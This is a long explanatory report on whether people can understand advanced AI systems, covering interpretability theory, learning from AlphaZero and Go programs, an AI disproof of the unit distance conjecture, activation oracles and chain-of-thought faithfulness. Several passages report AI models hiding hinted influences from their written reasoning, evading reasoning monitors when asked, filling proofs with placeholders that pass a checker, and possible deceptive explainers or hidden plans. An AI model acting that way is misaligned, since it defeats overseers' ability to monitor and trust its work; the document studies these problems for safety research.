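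The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis removes one reason to believe that FPT ≠ W[1], which would have followed if the hypothesis had been true. It doesn't prove that FPT = W[1]. Chen and Grohe (2006), in *An Isomorphism between Subexponential and Parameterized Complexity Theory*, proved that subexponential and parameterized complexity are closely connected. *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability* (2018) had already argued that FPT ≠ W[1] would be considerably harder to prove than P ≠ NP.

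*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2026) proves that several problems in checking two-layer networks are W[1]-hard when the parameter is the number of inputs. The refutation doesn't affect that proof. But the paper used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to conclude that no fixed-parameter method exists, and that conclusion now needs FPT ≠ W[1] as a separate assumption.

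### What the theorems permit

These results rule out a universal method for producing a complete, readable explanation of a network, or for determining whether it will ever misbehave. If P ≠ NP, they also rule out an efficient method that always finds the smallest circuit. They do not rule out accurate explanations of particular aspects of a model, proofs about particular models, or circuits small enough to be useful. Developers could also design networks that avoid the worst cases.

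The proofs apply to any reader, human or not. A superintelligence would face the same limits in explaining another superintelligence, except that it could read a much longer explanation. A system that knows more needs a longer complete explanation, but people can read at most about 4 billion bits a year, so complete explanations will increasingly exceed what people can read. Explanatory optimism, however, is about what is important for a machine's behaviour, and no theorem shows that an explanation of that must also get longer.

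## What people have been able to learn from systems that outperform them

Nobody has a superintelligence to study, but some systems outperform the best people at narrower tasks, and researchers have recorded what people learned from them. The evidence comes mostly from board games and, since May 2026, from mathematics. Nearly all of it is about outputs, such as a move or a proof. For example, a player can learn why a move is good without learning how the network chose it.

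### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

*Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* puts the rating of Stockfish 17, a leading chess program, above 3,600, while the best human player had 2,839 in August 2025. If the two ratings are comparable, the standard formula gives the human an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^((3,600 − 2,839)/400)) ≈ 0.012,

or about one point in 80 games.

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself without seeing any human games, so it might have ended up with concepts nothing like ours. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in it. They scored positions from 100,000 recorded human games for things like king safety and piece mobility, then tested whether a linear probe could predict those scores from the network's activations. The probes mostly did badly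 on the untrained network, but many improved quickly after about 32,000 of the million training steps. AlphaZero also came to give the pieces roughly the values found in chess books.

This is some evidence that a system can arrive at familiar concepts without learning from people, at least in a game that people invented. But a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the patterns they found in the later layers, and one standard measure of threats matched AlphaZero's activations less well as AlphaZero became very strong. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, and its deeper layers with only 50–65%.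 The paper calls the deeper representations "alien", but a low score could also mean that the network was using human concepts the researchers did not test for.

AlphaZero also learned different preferences in different training runs. In one well-known opening, Black has two replies that many experts consider equally good. Two of McGrath and colleagues' four runs strongly preferred one reply, and two strongly preferred the other. An explanation of one trained AlphaZero may therefore not fit another.

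### Teaching new concepts to world champions

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked, then tried to teach them. AlphaZero explores many continuations of a game before it settles on one. Let z⁺ₜ be its activations after t moves of the continuation it chose, and z⁻ₜ its activations after t moves of a worse one. The researchers looked for a list of weights, v, with as few large entries as possible, such that

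v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

Such a v picks out something that is more strongly present all the way through the better plan.

The search produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and quirks of single positions. To filter them, Schut and colleagues used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. They kept only concepts that the student lacked but could learn from examples well enough to play better in new positions. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from grandmasters' games accounted for them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games.

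Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts, without being told what the concepts were at any stage.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
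| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The sample is tiny, and no comparison group practised without AlphaZero's solutions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop where a black pawn could attack it, then retreated to the grandmaster's square. This seemingly pointless detour tempts Black to advance the pawn, which exposes the black king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would lose.

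Anyone who knows the rules can follow that explanation, and players already knew the idea of provoking a weakness, but the combination was new. Schut and colleagues found it much harder to say what this puzzle had in common with others for the same concept. Still, people can evidently learn to use a concept that nobody can yet put into words, since the grandmaster who studied these puzzles went from solving none of four to solving two.

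The study can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could never learn, because it selected for concepts that were easy to teach. In the 2026 essay *The Legibility Problem*, Carter says that top engines often play "too far past the human frontier" for people to fully understand, but gives no example. Some moves may have no explanation shorter than the list of variations that shows they work. The obstacle would then be the length of the explanation, and there may be no missing concept to teach.

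### How Go professionals improved

When AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, it played a move it calculated a person would choose only once in 10,000 times, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. The following year a stronger version beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes his reaction: "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". Within months a newer program, AlphaGo Zero, beat the version he had lost to by 89 games to 11.

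Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, measured what professionals learned from such programs. They collected 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals made between 2014 and 2020 and used an AI program to calculate, for each one,

gap = chance of winning after the AI's move − chance of winning after the player's move.

The average gap was 3.5 percentage points. From March 2016 players could study AlphaGo's moves, but this alone brought no meaningful improvement. The gap narrowed after October 2017, when players could use free programs that also showed the chance of winning from any position and the replies the program planned.

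The programs, and not just extra time to study, seem to have helped players improve. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Korean Army players, who had no access to the free programs, did not improve significantly while their peers did. It also cites a study in which the quality of play rose by two percentage points in under two years and then levelled off, with younger players gaining most. The professionals did more than copy the programs. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) covers 5.8 million moves since 1950 and links the improvement to moves that players had not tried before.

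The players could see the AI's evaluations and planned moves, which Shin and colleagues describe as observing its reasoning. The players became better at Go, but these additional outputs didn't explain why the network preferred one position to another.

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, tested when people retain strategies learned from AI. They had 1,155 people play a game in which the best strategy was to accept early losses to reach much larger rewards. A learning program found this strategy in under five minutes. In groups without machines, only one person in 600 discovered it. Another 15 groups had three machine players in the first of five generations, and people in each later generation could watch a player from the one before. People learned the strategy in all 15 groups, and nine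 groups kept it through the final generation. In each later generation of these groups, about 30–50% of the players could describe it in writing.

Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery will take hold if people would rarely find it themselves, can easily learn it, and can see that it works better. They designed their game to meet all three conditions. They think AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has so far not met the condition that people can easily learn the discovery. Its predictions are very good, but they have not given scientists a new intuition for how proteins fold.

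### From a machine's proof to a human one

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at that distance, which makes about 2n pairs. With a spacing of 1/5, each has 12, because a point one unit away can be five steps along a row or column, or three steps in one direction and four in the other. That makes about 6n pairs. With a spacing of 1/65, each has 36 neighbours. Refining the grid as n increases makes the number of pairs grow slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, so that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs would be below n^(1+ε) once n was large enough.

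On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. In a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, nine mathematicians gave a simplified proof and their reflections on it (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

Erdős's grid consists of the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. He stayed within this number system and used more and more of it. The model instead kept the range of sizes fixed and moved through an endless sequence of more complicated number systems. If f measures how complicated a system is, then, leaving aside a factor of two, it gives a set with

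at most Bᶠ points and at least Aᶠ unit distances, where A > B.

The number of unit distances is then at least the number of points raised to the power (log A / log B). If A were 110 and B were 100, the power would be about 1.02 however large f became. Any fixed power above 1 is enough to refute Erdős's conjecture.

The mathematicians checked the proof and improved it. The model had used many prime numbers at once, and Will Sawin noticed that one was enough. The finished argument takes a few pages, and Victor Wang thinks a reader could follow it after one or two graduate courses in algebraic number theory. This version gives a power of only 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026), dated a week after the announcement, reports that Sawin had already raised it to 1.014114.

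Sawin also explained why people had missed the construction. Any single number system gives the same rate of growth as Erdős's grid, so people had no reason to expect a sequence of them to do better. He worked out why the method runs into serious obstacles on two related problems, one of which is the same question in three dimensions. His ability to say how the argument would fare in untried cases is good evidence that he understands it.

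The mathematicians disagree about how far beyond people this result was. Noga Alon says the model did what many excellent researchers had tried and failed to do. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the same experts would have found a counterexample if someone had brought them together to look for one, but that nobody had a particular reason to.

Timothy Gowers suggests a way to measure such things. Suppose an expert could reconstruct a proof in time t after receiving k bits of hints. Without hints, the expert could try all 2ᵏ possibilities, so the difficulty is roughly

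2ᵏ + t.

The hint "look for a counterexample" might be worth one bit, but it was worth more here because almost everyone believed the conjecture. Gowers guesses that this proof needs fairly few hints, and that the human proof that settled a closely related Erdős problem would need quite a few more. He was measuring how hard a proof is to find, but the number of surprising ideas probably also affects how hard it is to absorb. If so, the unit distance proof was an easy test of human understanding. Thomas Bloom gives a "moderated yes" to whether it taught mathematicians something new about the problem, because it showed that number theory is more useful in geometry than they had suspected but brought no new geometric tools.

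### Checking without understanding

Anyone with a good enough calculator can confirm that

193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 2⁶⁷ − 1,

which proves that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime. The multiplication gives no hint of how anyone found the two factors.

Proof assistants such as Lean extend this to whole proofs. Someone writes the theorem and every step of the argument in a formal language, and a program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A reader who trusts the program doesn't need to understand the argument, but still has to understand the theorem's statement, definitions and assumptions.

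*Beyond the Library* (2026) describes an AI system that translated the unit distance proof into 14,831 lines of Lean. The translation assumes two earlier theorems without proving them, so the researchers compared both by hand with the published versions. A separate translation of roughly 33,000 lines makes the same assumptions. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes another attempt, which went wrong. Lean's library lacked the number theory the proof needed, and the automated system filled the gap with placeholders that passed the check but proved nothing. Someone has to know what the definitions are supposed to mean to notice a mistake like that.

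Experts checked, explained or simplified other AI results from 2026. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when certain functions built from polynomials can be reversed, was extremely quick to verify. The mathematician Terence Tao nevertheless published a "digestion" of it in July, and noted that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. Researchers simplified the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days. In November, Scott Aaronson reported that experts had read and understood the proof of a conjecture about quantum computers that bears his name, even though Lean had already certified the proof. The same month, a committee of five outside experts accepted OpenAI's computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of particle physics, is mathematically well defined, but complained that it did not properly credit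 the human work it relied on.

People's ability to simplify a proof is better evidence that they understand it than a committee's approval, because they have to know which parts of the argument matter before they can remove the rest. Identifying which ideas come from earlier work also helps, since it shows which are new. It is too early to judge how well people will understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with the help of AI in November.

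### Whether results will outrun their readers

Carter worries that AI systems will express scientific results in concepts that people don't share, especially once the systems build on one another's work. Carter calls this the "legibility problem" and distinguishes it from interpretability, since the problem would remain even if researchers could see everything inside the systems. Carter predicts that many discoveries would go unused, because "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed".

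But Carter's own examples suggest that people will probably use a discovery that visibly works, whether or not they understand it. People have taken the diabetes drug metformin for over 70 years without fully understanding how it works, and chess players trust engines whose choices make no sense to them. The greater danger may be that people come to depend on things they cannot explain, and so cannot tell when those things will fail.

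Mathematicians kept up with the unit distance proof. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) cites a public discussion of the best possible power, which began the day after the announcement, and an improved set of data from 6 June. But nine accomplished mathematicians gave their attention to this one result. If every such result needed nine experts for a week, a thousand results a year would occupy nearly 200 experts full time. Mathematics as a whole could probably spare them, but a small speciality could not. Daniel Litt, another of the nine, says that his area has very few practitioners, while AI systems work through whole lists of problems.

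Wang adds that checking went smoothly partly because the argument was short, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one. False proofs also take up readers' time. Wood warns that it will often be easier for an AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one. People could therefore fall behind on checking long before any single result was too hard for them.

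In a related argument, Park says that machines may be able to produce proofs, but people need years of training to interpret and question them, and some American universities are admitting fewer doctoral students. Park's essay is a plea for mathematics funding, and it does not show how many mathematicians would be enough. But Park rightly notes that researchers could decode the network that learned to add on a clock face only because they recognised the trigonometry in it. A shortage of trained people would therefore make it harder to understand the systems as well as their results.

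### Plans, designs and the system's own reasoning

Games and proofs are unusually favourable cases. People can see who won a game and check whether a proof is valid, so they can establish that an output is good before they try to understand it. An economic plan is harder to judge because its merits depend on facts about the world and on what the planner left out, and its results may take years to appear. People would then lack the visible advantage that helped the players studied by Brinkmann and colleagues recognise a better strategy. Formal checking would help only partly because, as Park points out, a valid proof can rest on false premises or answer a badly specified question.

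Designs fall in between. Engineers can test a new engine or material without knowing how an AI system came up with it, but test results alone, like those from the trials of the unexplained blood-pressure drug, are a poor basis for predicting how it will perform in new conditions.

These cases provide the least evidence about whether people can follow a system's own reasoning. The mathematicians could read reasoning that OpenAI's model wrote while it worked on the unit distance problem. Arul Shankar noticed that the model spent most of it trying to disprove the conjecture, which was generally believed to be true, and that it worked methodically once it reached the crucial idea. But the model based its construction of the number systems on the number 3, when 2 would have been slightly simpler. Alon and colleagues say the reason is unclear, apart from one line that mentions possible "nuisances"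 with 2. Gowers also raises the possibility that a lot of additional thought lies behind each written step.

The nine mathematicians can therefore justify every step of the proof, but they can't fully explain why the model chose those steps. This hardly matters in a proof, because a valid argument is still valid if some of its steps are odd choices. But an odd choice in a plan might serve an unstated purpose.

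## Whether AI can do the understanding for us

A person needed a few hours to understand how one of Anthropic's models handled a single short prompt, and nine mathematicians spent time on one AI proof. If AI systems could explain other AI systems, people would not have to do more work as models get larger, and the explainers might improve as fast as the models they explain.

### Labelling neurons

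An early large attempt came from OpenAI, where Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* sets out the three steps:

1. **Explain:** GPT-4 reads some passages, together with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short description, such as "Canadian cities".
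2. **Simulate:** using only the description, GPT-4 predicts how strongly the neuron will fire on each token of a passage.
3. **Score:** a program compares the predictions with the real activations. The score is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly, and about 0 if they have nothing to do with each other.

Suppose the passage is "She flew from Toronto to Paris via Montreal", and the neuron's activation is 8 for Toronto and Montreal, 6 for Paris and 0 for the other words. Given the description "Canadian cities", GPT-4 might predict 10 for Toronto and Montreal and 0 for everything else, and the description would score 0.84. The better description, "cities", would score 0.99. So a description can score well and still be wrong about Paris, and testing more passages would help only if enough of them mentioned cities outside Canada.

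GPT-4 wrote descriptions of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had a description that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI reported that most of these neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than people's. More capable models wrote better descriptions, but the method did worse when the model being described was larger, so it was unclear whether the models writing the descriptions would keep up.

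The descriptions also covered only what made a neuron fire, not what effect its firing had. A neuron that fires on full stops might help the model capitalise the next word or count sentences. OpenAI warned that some neurons might represent concepts people have no words for, which would be hard for a labeller to describe in English.

Researchers sometimes use an easier test, in which a model is given the description and only has to distinguish random text from passages where the neuron fired. The description "Canadian cities" would pass easily, because random text seldom mentions any city. A high score on this test is therefore weaker evidence that a description is right, and it can't be compared directly with the 2023 scores.

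### Asking about activations

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in plain English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, started from a copy of the model they wanted to study. They gave the copy a question with some placeholder tokens in front of it, and at each placeholder they added a recorded list of activations, v, to the copy's own activations, h:

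h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The double bars mean the length of a list, so the formula rescales v to the length of h before adding it. The researchers then trained the copy on about a million questions with known answers. Some were about the instructions in the original model's prompt, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and some asked for the words just before or after the recorded ones.

One test used models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, while the best earlier method of looking inside the model did so 4% of the time.

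An oracle could answer many questions correctly without learning anything about the model's thinking. Activations contain a lot of information about the text the model has just read, so the oracle might reconstruct the text and answer from that. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people, then recorded activations while the models read only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva", which doesn't reveal facts such as her favourite food. For the open models, the oracles answered about 14% of questions about such facts correctly, compared with about 5% before oracle training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the figure was 35%. The oracles therefore extracted some information from the activations but missed most of it. The trained models themselves answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly when asked directly.

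Oracles also guess, often giving definite answers with little support, as Karvonen and colleagues found with theirs, which they had not trained to express uncertainty. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to reduce both guessing and vague answers. They had an AI split a model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the first part's text but might be answerable from its activations. Training on such questions, along with other changes, raised the score on their new set of tests from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 means chance. They still call the gain in ability marginal and say the main improvement is ease of use.

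The easiest remedy Bauer and colleagues offer is to ask the same question ten times. On the secret-word task, an oracle asked 100 questions once each gets about 47 right. If users keep only the answers that at least eight of ten attempts agree on, about 19 remain, and 18 of them are right. Bauer and colleagues also found that some apparent failures came from the scoring. On one yes-or-no task, an oracle was right only half the time because it nearly always answered "no". But when it was given pairs of one "yes" case and one "no" case, it leaned further towards "yes" on the "yes" case in 83% of them.

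Asking the oracle repeatedly can't expose a mistake it makes every time. Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues trained small models to be fixated on either Italian food or military submarines, then built oracles from those models. According to MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026), each oracle was worse at detecting its own model's fixation but could still detect the other one. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes similar blind spots in oracles that differed only in which model's activations they were trained on.

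This is a serious problem for the most important uses. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), for example, uses an oracle to check whether a model believes it is being tested. The researchers put the two options in both orders, since an oracle may favour whichever comes last. That corrects for a known bias, but a blind spot inherited from the model would remain. Developers could build the oracle from an earlier version of the model, if they had one that they knew was unaffected.

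### What models write about their own reasoning

Current models usually write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. Bauer and colleagues concede that people can often learn as much by reading this text as by asking an oracle. The text is in plain language, but it may not match the computation that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that make a mistake in a written step and then reach the right answer without mentioning a correction.

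Researchers usually test this with hints. *CRoS* (2026), for example, starts with questions the model gets right and adds a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer on 40 of 100 questions, and its reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence on 10 of those 40, the disclosure rate is 25%. Questions where the hint didn't change the answer don't count.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open models with six kinds of hint, including a user's stated opinion and an answer hidden in the data attached to a question. Anthropic researchers had earlier tested two models in much the same way. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested commercial chatbots on medical questions.

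| Model | Questions | Hint disclosed when it influenced the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General and scientific | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General and scientific | 39% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash, lowest of Young's 12 | General and scientific | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, highest of Young's 12 | General and scientific | 89.9% |
| Claude | Medical | 51% |
| ChatGPT and Gemini | Medical | Almost never |

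The rates at which models acknowledge hints depend heavily on how researchers measure them. When Young graded the same 10,276 answers in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A simple keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, so a study that grades only final answers will find much less disclosure. The rates also depend on the type of hint. Young cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

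Written reasoning can still be useful when the rate is low. A model can take a hint without writing anything down, but it may be unable to solve a hard problem without writing out the steps. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests whether a model relies on its written reasoning by planting an error in it and letting the model continue. If the error carries through to the answer, the model was relying on the reasoning, whereas a correct answer means the reasoning was decorative. Whether the model relies on it depends on how difficult the task is. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

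If so, written reasoning tells us most about tasks at the edge of a model's ability, and a more capable model will have fewer of those. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when tests explicitly asked it to evade monitoring. OpenAI attributes this to the model's greater control over what it writes on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. The model still seemed to have trouble concealing the reasoning it needed for complex tasks.

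### Explanations that no person reads

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, no longer requires that people understand its explanation of a model. ARC wants to estimate the probability that a model's output is catastrophic, where a program classifies each output as catastrophic or not. The explanation would be a mathematical object that an algorithm uses to calculate this estimate. ARC's *Competing with sampling* says that this object might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. It describes the aim as "full, algorithmic understanding", in contrast to the partial, human understanding that most interpretability researchers want.

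The alternative of running the model many times and counting the catastrophes can miss rare ones. If one input in a billion causes a catastrophe, someone who tries a million random inputs has a 99.9% chance of seeing none, yet a model that handles a billion requests a day would cause about one a day.

A proof could cover every input, but proofs about networks tend to give weak guarantees. Suppose a network adds up 100 numbers, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and fails if the total reaches 50. Someone who can't prove anything about how the numbers are related has to allow for all of them being +1 at once. ARC's "heuristic explanations" instead treat the numbers as unrelated until someone points out a relationship, which puts the chance of failure at about one in 3.5 million. This estimate is much more useful, but it could be badly wrong. If 50 of the numbers always have the same sign as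 each other, the true chance is more than one in four.

*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), applies this approach to a small network that picks the largest of several numbers. The estimates came much closer to the network's true accuracy than the guarantees from earlier proofs. ARC's Jacob Hilton reports in the talk *Low probability estimation* that methods using a model's internals also beat simple sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs. The team has since moved to simpler, untrained networks with random weights.

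ARC is also working on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle, which holds that whatever people can estimate by random sampling, an algorithm that uses the network's structure can estimate at least as well. Even if the conjecture is true, it would not be enough, because sampling would miss a one-in-a-billion catastrophe, and ARC acknowledges that it can hope only to match sampling in the fully general case. To do better, it has to find structure in the particular networks people care about.

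The foundations also have gaps. In *Research update*, ARC researchers tried to define what it means for an estimator's errors to be unpredictable, rejected one natural definition because it failed even in simple cases, and left the question open. The forum post *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a harder problem. A search for explanations has limited capacity, which will go to whatever affects the model's performance most. A hidden plan to deceive people might hardly affect performance, so there must be some reason for the search to explain the plan and ignore the countless other details that affect performance just as little. In a 2026 reply, someone at ARC says that it now has much clearer answers to most of these questions, but doubts that critics will find them comforting. ARC's executive director calls the programme "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*, which seems fair.

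### Checking the explainer

All these proposals face a regress. If one AI system explains another, people need a reason to trust the explanation. A third system could check it, but then people need a reason to trust the third system, so the explanation is useful to them only to the extent that they have a way to check it.

The regress stops wherever checking takes less skill than explaining, as it does with a formal proof. For explanations of networks, the best such check is whether they correctly predict the effect of an intervention. Finding the Texas features in Claude took experts and special tools, but anyone can see whether the answer changes from Austin to Sacramento when California features replace them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include falsifiability in their definition of mechanistic interpretability, and a prediction like this can be publicly shown to be false. Someone else could choose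 the interventions, an AI explainer could commit to its predictions before they are run, and a short program could score the predictions.

The number of tests limits what this can establish. If an explanation is wrong about one intervention in ten, 20 random tests have an 88% chance of exposing it. If it is wrong about one in 10,000, reaching a 95% chance takes about 30,000 tests. Computers can run that many, but a dishonest explainer could still be accurate about everything except a rare case that nobody samples. Researchers can also plant a flaw in a model and see whether the explainer finds it, as they did with the secret words. Karvonen and colleagues warn that models with planted flaws are simpler than real ones, so success on them may not carry over.

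AI systems can already do useful safety research when the results are easy to check. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. Public tests already measured these failures, so someone had decided what to measure before the agents started. The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

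### Judging research

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can make such decisions when there is no automatic check. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals where a confident researcher clearly preferred one. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

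Even that 60%, about 55 of the 92 pairs, could be luck. A model that guessed would do at least as well about 4% of the time. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, so if all of them had guessed, there would have been a roughly even chance that at least one would score that high. In Fable 5's favour, its score rose from 48% to 60% as it used more computing effort, and it improved by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

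Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues count both among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. A model that does well on other tasks may therefore still do badly on this one.

Some of the errors look like poor judgement. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. But the human standard is weak too. Before discussion, and without filtering for confidence, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the models had little chance to investigate either. A low score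 shows that models disagree with these researchers, who could be wrong about which research will succeed.

Together, *TASTE* and *TasteVal* suggest that models' research judgement is much better when they can try things and see what happens, although the two tests differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research and had them design experiments, which a separate AI agent carried out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same result as the best human expert with less than half the computing power, although the margin of error runs from a small advantage to more than a fourfold one. Whether an explanation of a superintelligence is complete enough to rely on is closer to the questions in *TASTE*.

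### When only the machine understands

A person can learn something from an activation oracle even though a machine interpreted the activations. If the oracle reports that a model is working towards the word "tree", and changing those activations makes the model hint at something else, then people have a short explanation that predicts a new case, which is a small amount of understanding of their own.

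ARC's explanations would not give people this. At best, people would have a probability of catastrophe and good reason to believe it. Paul Teller's defence of the computer proof of the four-colour theorem applies up to a point, since people could understand why the estimating algorithm works while leaving the calculation to a computer. But mathematicians also know what each of the computer's checks contributes to that proof, whereas people using ARC's method would understand the algorithm without understanding the network.

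The estimate might be enough for deciding whether to switch a system on, but it would help less afterwards. If it rose from one in a billion to one in a thousand after an update, people would know that something had gone wrong but not what, and they would have to ask another machine to repair it. They would also have to write C, the program that decides which outputs are catastrophic. That is feasible for an output such as working instructions for a weapon, but nobody knows how to do it for an economic plan whose consequences no person can follow.
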